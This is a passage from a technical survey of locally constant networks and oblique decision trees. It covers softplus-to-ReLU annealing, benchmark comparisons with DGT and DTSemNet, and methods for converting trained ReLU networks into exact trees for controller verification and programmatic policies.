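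These figures leave out the number of features, D, and including it makes the saving look smaller. Back-propagation passes single numbers from unit to unit and only multiplies by the D feature weights at the end. It needs roughly M²·D/2 + M³/6 multiplications for all the units, compared with about M²·D/2 for the recursion. With 12 units and 2,048 features, as in the largest classification models that Lee and Jaakkola tried, the cubic term is negligible. The main advantage at that size is probably that one forward pass replaces twelve backward passes.

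Their earlier method with Alvarez-Melis also computes exact gradients for every unit without back-propagation, and it works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It needs a number of forward passes proportional to D, though these passes can run in parallel.

### Shared weights

An LCN with M units becomes a tree of depth M with up to 2^M leaves, but most trees of depth M do not correspond to any LCN with M units. This is because all the tests at the same depth in an LCN's tree come from a single unit, while each of the 2^M − 1 tests in an ordinary oblique tree has its own weights.

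In the toy tree, the two tests at depth 2 have weights (0, −3) and (−4, 1). Their difference is

(0, −3) − (−4, 1) = (4, −4) = 4·(1, −1),

which is a multiple of the root's weights. The 4 is the weight that the second unit gives to a1. The constants obey the same rule, since 8 − 4 = 4·1. As a result, the boundaries of all three tests pass through one point, (5/3, 8/3). Three lines chosen freely would rarely do that.

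Lee and Jaakkola's Lemma 6 states the general rule for weights. If the paths to two nodes at the same depth have the same results for every earlier test except one, the difference between the nodes' weights is a multiple of that test's weights. Proposition 7 states that if the paths differ in n results, the difference is a combination of the weights of those n tests.

Adding a third unit to the toy network shows both rules at work. Let z3 = x1 + x2 + 2·a1 + a2 − 5. Substituting for a1 and a2 gives four tests at depth 3:

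| States of units 1 and 2 | Test at depth 3 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x1 + x2 − 5 ≥ 0 |
| (0, 1) | −3x1 + 2x2 − 1 ≥ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3x1 − x2 − 3 ≥ 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3x1 − 4x2 + 5 ≥ 0 |

The paths to the tests for (1, 1) and (0, 1) differ only in the state of the first unit. The weights of these two tests differ by (3, −4) − (−3, 2) = (6, −6), which is 6 times the root's weights. For (1, 1) and (0, 0), where both states differ, the difference is (2, −5) = 2·(1, −1) + 1·(0, −3), a combination of the weights of the two tests on the path to (1, 1).

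The rule is closely related to the restriction on how a ReLU network's gradient can jump. That restriction applies to the output and to z for any hidden unit, because both are continuous.

The PROSE tree shows which trees this excludes. When the total reaches 10, the data count needed for a yes jumps from 6 to 15. No single unit can carry out both of these tests behind a unit that tests total ≥ 10. Its z would have to be zero at a data count of 6 on one side of the boundary and at 15 on the other, and so could not be continuous. The next change, from 15 to 30, has the same problem. But when the total reaches 50, the threshold changes from 30 to 60% of the total, which is also 30 at that point. One unit can therefore cover both cases by computing

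z = data − 30 − 0.6·max(0, total − 50).

This reduces the network from seven units to six. Trees written by hand often have thresholds that change abruptly from branch to branch, so I expect sharing to save few units for most of them.

For trees learned from data, sharing parameters between tests can greatly reduce how many numbers must be stored. An LCN with 12 units and 2,048 features has 24,654 weights and biases in its hidden units. Its equivalent tree has 4,095 tests, and storing each one separately would take about 8.4 million numbers. Lee and Jaakkola describe this sharing as strong regularization, which limits the model's ability to fit noise.

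They also claim an exponential saving for the leaves, but there is no saving at the sizes they used. A linear g_φ for this network has 24,576 weights per output, one for each entry of the Jacobian, while a list of leaf values would have 4,096 numbers.

Sharing also affects parts of the tree that no training example reaches. The data provide no way to choose a value for an empty leaf in an ordinary tree. But every example that changes a unit's weights in an LCN can change all the tests at that depth, and g_φ returns an output for any Jacobian. On Bace, a small dataset of molecules, Lee and Jaakkola found that the training data produced 86 of the 4,096 patterns of a 12-unit network. About 8% of the test molecules had a pattern absent from the training data, and the network predicted these roughly as well as the others.

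The unused patterns may still be feasible. If the feature weights of the 12 units are linearly independent, so are the weights of the 12 tests on any path, and every combination of results occurs for some real-valued input, but the molecules occupy only a small part of the input space.

### Converting back and forth

The equivalence of the two classes does not limit how much a model grows when it is converted. Converting a depth-T tree into a network gives 2^T − 1 units, and converting that network back gives a tree of depth 2^T − 1. The PROSE tree, which has depth 3 and eight leaves, becomes a network of seven units and then a tree of depth 7 with 128 leaves.

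Most of those leaves are unreachable. Seven lines divide the plane into at most 29 regions, and these seven make only 21 because several are parallel and some meet at the same point. For a depth-5 tree with two features, at most 497 of about two billion leaves are reachable.

With more features the branches can become feasible, because a layer with no more units than features can produce every pattern. A depth-3 tree with seven or more features can return as a tree with 128 reachable leaves, 16 copies of each original leaf. In either case, removing every test whose two subtrees compute the same function recovers a small tree, as long as the unit for each test comes before the units for the tests below it.

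*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) avoids this growth with a different encoding, called DTSemNet, which also has one trainable unit for each test but uses no table. For each test value z, the network computes max(0, z) and max(0, −z), one of which is |z| and the other 0. A layer with fixed weights of 0 and 1 then gives each leaf a score, which is the sum of |z| over all the tests in the tree except those on the leaf's path whose result for the input leads away from that leaf. The network selects the leaf with the highest score.

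For the toy tree at the input (0, 0), the three test values are 1 at the root, 8 for −3x2 + 8 and 4 for −4x1 + x2 + 4, which add up to 13. The leaf for (1, 1) matches every test on its path and scores the full 13. The leaf for (1, 0) loses 8 and scores 5, the leaf for (0, 1) loses 1 and scores 12, and the leaf for (0, 0) loses 1 and 4 and scores 8. The highest score belongs to (1, 1), which is also the leaf the tree reaches. This holds for every input that is not exactly on a boundary, because the correct leaf loses nothing and every other leaf has at least one wrong answer on its path.

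Since each test has its own trainable unit, DTSemNet can represent every oblique tree of a given shape, and it converts back to a tree of the same shape. Because it shares no weights, a depth-12 tree needs 4,095 trainable units, whereas an LCN of that depth has 12. *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation* also rewrites oblique trees exactly, using ReLUs for branching and identifying the leaf by the smallest value instead of the largest.

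## Training with softplus, and what the experiments found

A locally constant network can represent any oblique tree, but plain gradient descent is bad at finding a good one because the output depends on the on-off states of the hidden units, which small changes to the weights usually don't affect. Lee and Jaakkola therefore begin training with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and gradually switch to ReLU. In 2019, this produced more accurate single trees on five molecular datasets than the other methods they tried. Newer methods have since outperformed it on most other data.

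### Why gradient descent fails on a hard network

Gradient descent calculates how the prediction error would change if each weight changed very slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Moving a split in an LCN very slightly almost always leaves the error unchanged, because the output changes only for inputs that end up on the other side of the split, and a training example almost never lies exactly on one.

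In the toy network, z1 is 1 at the input (0, 0) and the output is 10. Raising the first unit's bias from 1 to 1.1 moves the root split, but z1 stays positive, so the activation pattern, the Jacobian and the output stay the same. The derivative of the output with respect to that bias is therefore zero. If g_φ also receives the intercepts of the local linear models, as it does in Lee and Jaakkola's experiments, this derivative can be nonzero. But it only measures how the bias changes the value in the leaf, and gives no information about where the split should go.

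The feature weights get a similar indirect signal, because they appear in the Jacobian. With the linear g_φ from the previous section, raising the first unit's weight on x1 from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output at (0, 0) from 10 to about 9.3. The same change also tilts the root split, so gradient descent moves the splits of a hard LCN as a side effect of adjusting its leaf values.

A unit that is off has zero gradient, so if it is off for every training example, its weights stop changing.

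Ordinary ReLU networks also have trouble with units that are always off, but they get a direct signal about the boundaries of active units. Their output includes a1, which equals z1 when the unit is on, so raising the bias by 0.1 changes the output immediately. An LCN loses this signal because it discards the linear part and keeps only the region.

### Softplus

Softplus replaces max(0, z) with

(1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)),

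where β sets the sharpness. Its derivative is the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the recursion for the gradients of the hidden units, the sigmoid takes the place of the on-off state o_i, so each unit has a gate that can be partly open. With β = 1 and z = 1, the gate is at 0.73.

The gap between softplus and ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals ln 2/β. That is 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.069 for β = 10. An LCN uses the gates, though, and their error behaves differently. When z is at a distance |z| from zero, the gate differs from its correct value of 0 or 1 by

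1/(1 + exp(β|z|)).

For |z| = 1, this error is 0.27 with β = 1 and 0.000045 with β = 10. At z = 0 it is 1/2 for every β. Increasing β therefore narrows the band of inputs with badly wrong gates but never removes it. The error is below 1% only when |z| is greater than about 4.6/β.

Errors in one gate carry over to the units that depend on it. At (0, 0), the gradient of a2 in the toy network is (0, −3) with ReLU. With softplus and β = 1, the first gate is at 0.731 and the second is almost fully open, so the gradient is close to

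(−4, 1) + 4·0.731·(1, −1) = (−1.08, −1.92).

The second unit now responds to x1, because a gate at 0.731 lets through too little to cancel the direct weight of −4. With β = 10, the gradient is again about (0, −3).

For training, the useful property is that the sigmoid has a positive slope everywhere, so every bias and every off unit gets some signal. If s1 and s2 are the two gates, the linear g_φ for the toy network gives

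40 − 20·s1 − 10·s2.

With β = 1, the derivative of this output with respect to the first unit's bias at (0, 0) is about −3.9, compared with 0 in the hard network. With β = 10, it is −0.009. A sharp softplus closely approximates the tree, but for examples that are not near a split it gives almost as little signal as the tree.

### Annealing from softplus to ReLU

Annealing means starting with a smooth activation and making it harder as training goes on. Lee and Jaakkola use

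a = λ·max(0, z) + (1 − λ)·log(1 + exp(z)),

where λ is the current epoch divided by the total number of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The activation is almost pure softplus at the start and exactly ReLU in the last epoch. Halfway through, the gradient of a2 at (0, 0) would be (−0.54, −2.46), the midpoint between the softplus and ReLU values.

This rule mixes two functions and keeps β at 1 throughout. The gate becomes λ times the hard state plus 1 − λ times the sigmoid, so it jumps by λ at z = 0 and has a gentle slope on either side. As λ grows, the slope gets shallower in proportion to 1 − λ, but its width stays the same. Examples far from a split therefore keep contributing until late in training. If β rose instead, their signal would shrink exponentially with distance.

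Mixing also ends with an exact tree, because λ reaches 1. A softplus with finite β never becomes a ReLU, so it must be replaced with one after training, which can change the predictions. These are reasons to expect mixing to work better than sharpening, but Lee and Jaakkola report no experiment comparing the two.

For classification, training lasts 30 epochs, and the learning rate is divided by 10 after every 10 epochs. It has fallen to a tenth of its original value by the time ReLU makes up a third of the mixture, and to a hundredth by two thirds. The splits probably move most while the network is still largely softplus, with the later epochs adapting the result to hard gates.

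Annealing is also hard to use in reinforcement learning, because the schedule needs a known end and the agent keeps learning from its own experience. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, considers LCNs unsuitable for such incremental training because it is unclear how each new update should repeat the schedule.

### DropConnect

Lee and Jaakkola combine annealing with DropConnect, a 2013 method that sets randomly chosen weights to zero during training. They consider the better-known dropout, which switches off whole units, too drastic for a network with at most twelve units.

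In an LCN, removing one weight can change tests across a whole level of the tree. For example, the second unit of the toy network has weight 4 on a1. If DropConnect removes this weight, both tests at depth 2 become −4x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0, and the second test no longer depends on the first. Removing weights in this way reduces overfitting by keeping the model from relying too heavily on any one connection.

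DropConnect can also switch on a unit that is off. The first unit is off at (0, 3), where z1 = 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. If DropConnect temporarily sets its weight on x2 to zero, z1 becomes 1 and the unit turns on. Its remaining weights then get a signal from this example, which they could not get while the unit was off.

### Results on molecular data

Lee and Jaakkola tested LCNs on five datasets from MoleculeNet, a benchmark for predicting properties of molecules. Four are classification tasks with 2,048 yes-or-no indicators of chemical substructures as features. The fifth, PDBbind, is a regression task whose features describe pairs of a protein and a small molecule that binds to it. SIDER has 27 labels and Tox21 has 12, and Lee and Jaakkola trained a separate model for each label and averaged the scores.

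The single-tree baselines came from three algorithms. CART grows axis-aligned trees greedily, one split at a time. HHCART also grows trees greedily, but it makes oblique splits by projecting the data and then searching for axis-aligned cuts. TAO, short for tree alternating optimization, starts with a complete tree and repeatedly retrains the test at each node. TAO had no results on PDBbind because the version available then handled only classification.

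Lee and Jaakkola tried depths from 2 to 12 for every method in this group and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The classification scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The PDBbind scores are root mean squared errors (RMSE), so lower is better. ALCN is the smooth variant and ELCN is the ensemble, both discussed below.

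| Dataset | Examples | Best other single tree | LCN | ALCN | ELCN | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bace | 1,513 | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.869 |
| HIV | 41,127 | 0.636 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.796 |
| SIDER | 1,427 | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 | 7,831 | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| PDBbind (RMSE) | 11,908 | 1.530 | 1.508 | 1.369 | 1.219 | 1.256 |

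The paper's introduction claims that LCNs always beat other oblique trees "by a large margin". That is fair for Bace, HIV and Tox21, where the lead is about 0.1. On PDBbind, the error is only 1.4% lower, and the difference of 0.022 is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.017 across seeds. The standard deviations also understate the uncertainty on the small datasets, because every seed used the same training and test molecules.

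On HIV, they also tested the method with parts removed. Without annealing, the network did not fit even the training data well. Annealing fixed this, and DropConnect improved both training and test performance. TAO fitted the training data about as well as the LCN. As depth increased, however, TAO and the other tree methods quickly overfitted, while the LCN kept improving on test data. Lee and Jaakkola attribute the difference to weight sharing in the LCN, where an extra level adds only one hidden unit. This is plausible, but DropConnect, which is hard to reproduce in an ordinary tree, may also have helped the LCN.

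### The smooth variant and the ensemble

An approximately locally constant network (ALCN) keeps λ at 0 and never switches to ReLU. It did better than the LCN on all five datasets, raising AUC by 0.010 to 0.033 and reducing the error on PDBbind from 1.508 to 1.369. Lee and Jaakkola expected this, because an LCN with M units can produce at most 2^M different outputs. An ALCN can vary its output within a region, which helps most when the task is to predict a number.

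But an ALCN is no longer a decision tree. With β = 1, the toy network returns 15.4 at (0, 0) and 17.6 at (0, 0.5), although both points belong to a leaf whose value is 10. Larger weights would push the gates closer to 0 and 1, but ALCN training does not require this.

The same applies to the ensemble, ELCN, which adds the outputs of many networks. Its base model is the ALCN, so it is a sum of smooth functions and not a forest of oblique trees. Lee and Jaakkola fit the first network, freeze it, fit a second so that the sum of the two predicts well, and so on, up to 64 networks for classification and 512 for regression. Once a network is frozen, only its predictions have to stay in memory.

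ELCN beat gradient-boosted trees on every dataset. It did better than random forests on Bace and PDBbind, matched them on SIDER, and did worse on HIV and Tox21. A random forest outperformed the single LCN on all five datasets, so even in 2019 the argument for LCNs applied only to people who wanted a single tree.

### How many leaves the networks used

Adding depth to Lee and Jaakkola's networks for Bace did little to increase the number of leaves that training molecules reached. The molecules reached 72, 58, 85, 103 and 86 leaves in networks with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units, although the number of possible leaves rose from 256 to 4,096. The learned tree is therefore much smaller than its depth suggests, at least on the training data.

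At depth 12, 7.9% of test molecules fell in leaves that no training molecule had reached. The AUC for these molecules was 0.889, compared with 0.839 for the rest. Lee and Jaakkola take this as a sign that the model predicts well in unseen leaves, but the evidence is weak because so few molecules are involved. MoleculeNet usually holds out a tenth of a dataset for testing, which for Bace is about 150 molecules, so 7.9% is about twelve. At depth 9 it would be two. AUC can vary a lot by chance in such small samples, and at depth 11 it was lower in the unseen leaves, at 0.773 compared with 0.843 for the rest.

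### Quantized gradients

Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021) keep the tree hard throughout training in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*. Their method, Dense Gradient Trees (DGT), gives every test its own weights. It computes predictions with exact yes-or-no tests, but computes the gradient as if each test had a slope of 1 where |z| is at most 1, and 0 elsewhere. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator. The tree's true gradient is zero, but the substitute gradient gives a direction in which to move the splits.

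They also reran Lee and Jaakkola's public code, using depths of up to 10 and searching over learning rates and the size of g_φ. The table below gives those results next to later results for DTSemNet, which Panda and colleagues ran at the same tree heights as DGT. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for the AUCs in the last two rows.

| Dataset | CART | LCN | DGT | DTSemNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
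| Letter | 70.1 | 66.3 | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| ForestCover | 77.9 | 67.1 | 79.3 | – |
| MNIST | 85.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Pendigits | 89.9 | 93.3 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Connect4 | 74.0 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Protein | 57.5 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| HIV (AUC) | 0.562 | 0.738 | 0.712 | – |
| Bace (AUC) | 0.697 | 0.791 | 0.767 | – |

On Letter and ForestCover, the LCN did worse than a plain axis-aligned tree. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that this is because an LCN of a given height can represent only some of the trees of that height. The parameter counts support this explanation. Letter has 16 features, so an LCN with ten units has only 215 weights and biases to place all its splits, while an unrestricted oblique tree of height 10 has 17,391. The molecular data has 2,048 features, which gives ten units more than 20,000 weights and biases, so sharing them among the splits is a much milder restriction.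 Bace also has fewer molecules than features, which makes any restriction on the model more useful.

This comparison limits both models to the same height, which is reasonable if short paths matter. It does not show that an LCN with a similar number of parameters would do badly on Letter, but that network would have about 170 units and its equivalent tree would be about 170 levels deep.

PDBbind was a poor test of trees. In the rerun, LCN and DGT both had an error of 1.39, well below the 1.508 that Lee and Jaakkola reported for their LCN. Ridge regression, which fits one linear function to the entire dataset, had an error of 1.35, lower than either tree and slightly lower than the original ALCN.

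Karthikeyan and colleagues also criticize annealing, arguing that a sigmoid of increasing sharpness never becomes a hard test, so the final conversion to a tree can lose a lot of accuracy. In DGT, replacing the straight-through estimator with an annealed sigmoid raised the error from 2.15 to 2.31 on the Abalone dataset, but only from 1.72 to 1.73 on Ailerons. Neither the objection nor the experiment applies directly to Lee and Jaakkola's mixture, which ends in exact ReLUs.

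Their tests of TEL, a 2020 method with a setting that controls how soft the splits are, show how much accuracy can drop with hard splits. On Letter, TEL reached 95.2% with soft splits and 60.3% with nearly hard ones. ALCNs beat LCNs by much less, but the softer model was more accurate in both comparisons.

### DTSemNet

DTSemNet, the encoding that scores each leaf by a sum of |z| terms, gets useful gradients from hard splits without a substitute. For the toy tree at (0, 0), the correct leaf scores 13 and the leaf for (0, 1) scores 12, a difference equal to the value of z at the root. Raising the root's bias by 0.1 widens the difference to 1.1, so the position of the split directly affects the scores. No test can get stuck in the off state, because one of max(0, z) and max(0, −z) is always active.

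*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) introduced the method, and Panda and colleagues extended it in 2026. They call it "approximation-free" because the network trained by gradient descent selects exactly the same leaf as the tree. As with any neural classifier, the training loss still rewards a large gap between scores instead of counting mistakes.

DTSemNet matched or beat DGT, TAO and CART on all 22 classification datasets tested. A hardened Adaptive Neural Tree, which has neural networks at its nodes instead of linear tests, did better than DTSemNet on MNIST and slightly better on Protein. DTSemNet's advantage over DGT seems to come mainly from fitting the training data better. On MNIST, DTSemNet reached 98.8% accuracy on the training data, compared with 96.9% for DGT, and both scored about 2.6 points lower on the test data.

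Panda and colleagues did not include LCN in their comparison. They list Lee and Jaakkola among researchers who use soft decisions and end up with a soft tree, which is true of ALCNs but not of LCNs. The DTSemNet and LCN scores come from two tables that share eight datasets, and DTSemNet scores higher on all eight, by 23 points on Letter and about one on Protein.

Zero gradients return in regression, where DTSemNet puts a linear function in each leaf and uses its scores only to select one leaf. Small changes to the scores usually don't change the selection, so the gradient through this step is usually zero. The 2024 version used a straight-through estimator here, which had two drawbacks. The gradient for the splits depended on the outputs of all the leaves, even those far from the input's path. Each example also trained only the selected leaf's function, so an example that moved to another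 leaf was evaluated with a function that had not been trained on it.

The 2026 version also uses annealing, but of a different kind. It starts by averaging the outputs of the four highest-scoring leaves, with more weight on higher scores, and gradually reduces the number to one. Once only one leaf remains, the splits get no gradient, so the method freezes them and trains only the leaves. On CTSlice, a dataset of medical scans, this reduced the error from 1.45 to 1.09. In one run, 20 leaves ended up with more than 180 examples each, compared with 8 under the straight-through estimator. Like Lee and Jaakkola's method, it learns the splits while the model is soft and hardens the model at the end.

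*LHT* (2025) sets each oblique split directly from differences between average feature values, without gradient descent or any other iterative optimization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that oblique splits can capture complex patterns with fewer nodes but are harder to interpret, especially when they involve many features.

### Whether the lead has lasted

LCNs have fallen well behind on general tabular data, but it is less clear whether they have on molecular data. In the 2021 rerun, LCN was still ahead of DGT on HIV and Bace, although TEL with nearly hard splits scored 0.810 on Bace, against 0.791 for LCN. Panda and colleagues tested their DTSemNet trees on PDBbind but not on any of the four molecular classification tasks. With four linear leaves, the trees had errors of 1.33 to 1.34 on PDBbind, barely better than ridge regression.

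A simpler method may make the annealing unnecessary. Orfanos used standard back-propagation to train ordinary ReLU networks, which are equivalent to linear-leaf trees, on the same five datasets and data splits. The networks had two hidden layers of eight units. Their average scores were better than those Lee and Jaakkola reported for LCN on HIV (0.741), SIDER (0.656), Tox21 (0.796) and PDBbind (1.467), and worse on Bace (0.815). They had about 16,000 parameters, compared with 43,000 to 5.8 million for the LCNs.

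The differences are mostly smaller than the standard deviations (0.088 on SIDER and 0.071 on Tox21), so they do not show that ordinary networks are better. Lee and Jaakkola's ordinary ReLU networks also beat their LCNs on HIV, SIDER and Tox21 but did much worse on PDBbind, with an error of 1.627. Linear leaves also have an advantage in AUC because they can rank molecules within a leaf, while constant leaves give them all the same score. Orfanos's results suggest that ordinary training is enough when a linear function in each leaf is acceptable, but ordinarily trained networks are no substitute for an LCN when each leaf must be constant.

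## Converting a trained ReLU network into a decision tree

A program can rewrite any trained ReLU network as a linear-leaf tree without retraining. The tree has the same tests as the tree of an LCN with the same hidden units, but each leaf holds a local linear model instead of a constant from a table. The full tree is rarely practical, because it has one level for every hidden unit and each level can have twice as many nodes as the one above. Converters therefore omit branches, and the rule for omitting them determines whether the tree matches the network on every input or only on the data used to build it.

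### One unit at a time

The converter keeps a record of each unit's output as a function of the input features. On any one path through the tree this function is affine, so a row of numbers is enough to describe it. For the toy network, the row for z1 is (1, −1 | 1), with the constant after the bar. This gives the root test, x1 − x2 + 1 > 0. (Published converters generally count a unit with z = 0 as off. The choice changes no output, because the ReLU returns 0 either way.)

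Each test result fixes one gate. If the first unit is on, its output equals z1 and the row stays as it is. If the unit is off, its output is 0 and the converter replaces the row with (0, 0 | 0). It then combines the recorded rows, using the network's own weights, to get the row for the next unit. The second unit has weights −4 and 1 on the features, weight 4 on a1, and a bias of 4, so its row is

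first unit on: (−4, 1 | 4) + 4·(1, −1 | 1) = (0, −3 | 8)

first unit off: (−4, 1 | 4) + 4·(0, 0 | 0) = (−4, 1 | 4).

These rows are the two tests at depth 2. The output follows in the same way. Since f = a2 − a1, the path on which both units are on ends with

(0, −3 | 8) − (1, −1 | 1) = (−1, −2 | 7),

so its leaf holds −x1 − 2x2 + 7. The other three leaves receive the remaining local linear models.

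In a network with ordinary layers, a converter can process a whole layer at once by stacking the rows into a matrix, which Monke and colleagues call the effective weight matrix. To get the matrix for the next layer, the converter sets the rows of the inactive units to zero and multiplies by that layer's weights. Every node below can reuse the result, so the converter does not have to multiply out the whole network again for each path.

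*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, by Orfanos and Lelis, presents the same procedure recursively. The recursion completes the "on" branch of a unit before building the "off" branch. A proof by induction on the layers shows that the tree and the network agree on every input. The method also works for networks in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, as in the toy network, and for leaky ReLUs, with the small slope in place of zero.

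### Adding tests for class labels

To turn f into a class label, the converter adds the sign test described earlier, which assigns class 1 when f > 0. If the network applies a logistic function to f, the converter can ignore it, because the function's output is above 0.5 exactly when f > 0.

In the toy network, three of the four leaves already have a single class. For the pattern (0, 0), f is 0, so the class is 0. For (0, 1), f equals z2, which is positive there, so the class is 1. For (1, 0), f is −a1, which is negative, so the class is 0. The region of (1, 1) contains both classes, since f is 7 at the input x = (0, 0) and −3 at x = (10, 0). That leaf needs the extra test −x1 − 2x2 + 7 > 0, so the finished tree has five leaves, each with a single class. The algorithm of Orfanos and Lelis adds the final test on every path, which would give eight leaves here, three of them unreachable.

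With more classes, the network predicts the class with the largest output. The tree can find this class by comparing the first output with the second, the larger of those with the third, and so on. Each comparison is an oblique test because the difference between two affine functions is affine. With ten classes, this adds nine tests to every path and up to 512 leaves below each original leaf.

### From EC-DT to a formal proof

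Orfanos and Lelis trace the link between ReLU networks and oblique trees to Montúfar and colleagues' 2014 paper on linear regions and a 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues. In 2020, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published EC-DT, an exact conversion for fully connected ReLU classifiers. They also gave an approximate version that needs less computation, according to Monke and colleagues.

Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) extended the claim to regression and to convolutional and recurrent networks, and introduced effective weight matrices. Monke and colleagues later adapted these matrices and criticised the earlier work on conversion for lacking practical implementations or leaving gaps in the mathematics, such as omitting bias terms. Without biases, every boundary of a ReLU network is made up of pieces of hyperplanes through the origin. The constant input described earlier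 is an easy way to include them.

Villani and McBurney set out to prove Aytekin's observation formally. Their theorem is that every feed-forward ReLU network has a tree with linear leaves that agrees with it on the whole input space. They map each activation pattern to a path and store the weights and intercept of the pattern's local linear model in the leaf. In the proof, they mistakenly match the tree's vertices one-to-one with the network's units. The toy network, for example, has two units, but its tree has three tests. The units correspond to levels of the tree, and the argument works with that correction.

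The theorem guarantees that a tree exists, but not that the tree fits in a computer's memory. Villani and McBurney acknowledge that some patterns have empty regions and that finding and storing all the regions is difficult.

### Pruning branches that no input can reach

Orfanos and Lelis illustrate their algorithm with a small network that has two inputs and one layer of three hidden units:

z1 = −2.7x1 − 0.8x2 − 0.4

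z2 = 0.2x1 + 2x2 + 0.6

z3 = x1 − 0.1x2 + 1.2

The full tree has eight paths, but no input can follow one of them. For every input,

2.02·z1 + 1.07·z2 + 5.24·z3 = 6.122,

because the terms in x1 and x2 cancel. If all three units were off, the left side would be zero or negative. The pattern (0, 0, 0) is therefore infeasible. Once the first two units are off, the third must be on, and the tree does not need to test it.

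A converter can find such cases with linear programming, because the path to a node defines a set of linear inequalities. The converter checks whether any input satisfies all of these inequalities and z > 0, and then whether any input satisfies all of them and z ≤ 0. If only one check succeeds, the unit's state is already settled and the converter skips the test.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) built a converter on this principle. A controller takes the current state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, and selects an action. Their networks select the action with the largest output. At each node, the algorithm splits on the earliest hidden unit that can still be either on or off. When no such unit remains, it compares pairs of outputs that can both still be the largest. When only one action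 can still be selected, it creates a leaf.

The result is an ordinary oblique tree, though they call it a "soft decision tree" because each node applies a sigmoid to its weighted sum. The node then compares the sigmoid with 0.5, which is the same as testing whether the sum is positive, and each leaf gives a single action.

One of their examples has a single hidden unit with z = x and three outputs, 0.001, 0 and max(0, x). If x ≤ 0, the first output is largest, so the tree returns the first action. Otherwise it tests x > 0.001 and returns the third action if true and the first if false. The second output is never largest, so the tree has three leaves, while adding every possible test would give eight. The algorithm does not look for the smallest tree, and here the single test x > 0.001 would select the same actions with two leaves.

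### How large the controller trees are

Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. For D inputs, K outputs and hidden layers of widths n1, n2 and so on, the bound is of order

(n1^D / D!) · (n2^D / D!) · … · 2^K.

The formula raises each width to the power of the number of inputs, so the growth is modest only when there are few inputs. With two inputs, three outputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it gives about 2.1 million, far below the 2^64 conceivable activation patterns. With four inputs, two outputs and the same hidden layers, it gives 7.6 billion. The formula also assumes that layers are much wider than the number of inputs. For a layer of 100 units with 784 inputs, it gives a number far below 1, although such a layer can have 2^100 regions.

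Actual trees are probably much smaller than the bound. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for randomly initialised networks suggests about 64²/2 = 2,048 regions for the network with two inputs, not counting further splits between actions.

The experiments used two standard control problems. In MountainCar, the controller must get a car with a weak engine out of a valley, and it receives two inputs, position and velocity. In CartPole, it must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and it receives four inputs. Chang and colleagues converted each of their networks in less than a minute. Pruning removed a larger share of the full tree for networks with more layers. The CartPole trees grew faster than the MountainCar trees, which the researchers attribute to CartPole's larger number of inputs.

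The trees were intended for formal verification, which means proving that a controller reaches its goal from every starting state in a given range. To verify a network, a solver needs an extra variable for each hidden unit at each time step, with an either-or condition for the ReLU. The formula for a tree only has variables for the inputs and the action.

For the smallest MountainCar controller, with one hidden unit and a three-leaf tree, the solver stayed within its 60,000-second limit for up to 38 time steps with the network and 64 with the tree. For CartPole, the same method failed beyond 10 steps with every controller. A coarser method repeatedly encloses the reachable states in a rectangle and continues from there. With this method, the trees were up to 21 times faster to verify than the networks on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole.

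These gains come from one in-house solver, and Chang and colleagues leave a fuller comparison with the best verification tools to future work. The trees also become slower to run as the networks get deeper. Chang and colleagues propose verifying the tree but using the network to control the system, which is safe only because the two agree on every possible state.

### Converting policies into programs

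To get policies (rules for choosing actions) in the form of short programs, Orfanos and Lelis train a small ReLU network and convert it into a program. Most earlier methods instead trained a network and then searched for a program that imitated it. During training, the ReLU network chooses actions and a second network, the critic, estimates how good the situation is. Orfanos and Lelis convert only the first network, so the critic can be as large as they like.

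They tested the method on eight simulated control tasks. With six hidden units, the tree has depth 6 and at most 64 leaves, each with a linear function for every component of the action. The same depth was used for π-PRL, a rival method that trains the tree itself by gradient descent. During training, the time π-PRL takes to evaluate a state grows exponentially with depth, while a network's grows only linearly.

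They also trained policies with 32 hidden units and removed the paths that each policy did not use while running. The table gives average rewards (higher is better) and the approximate number of paths used over 100 episodes. The path counts are calculated from the base-2 logarithms they report.

| Task | π-PRL, depth 6 | 6 units | 32 units, pruned | Paths used with 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
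| Reacher | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | 510 |
| Walker2D | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Hopper | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 366 | 271 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 274 | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
| Pendulum | −145 | −137 | −142 | 260 |

According to the paper's text, the six-unit policies beat π-PRL on six of the eight tasks, but the paper's table shows them ahead on only five, with π-PRL ahead on Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each average covers only three to five training runs. The 32-unit policies beat π-PRL on six tasks and almost match it on Ant.

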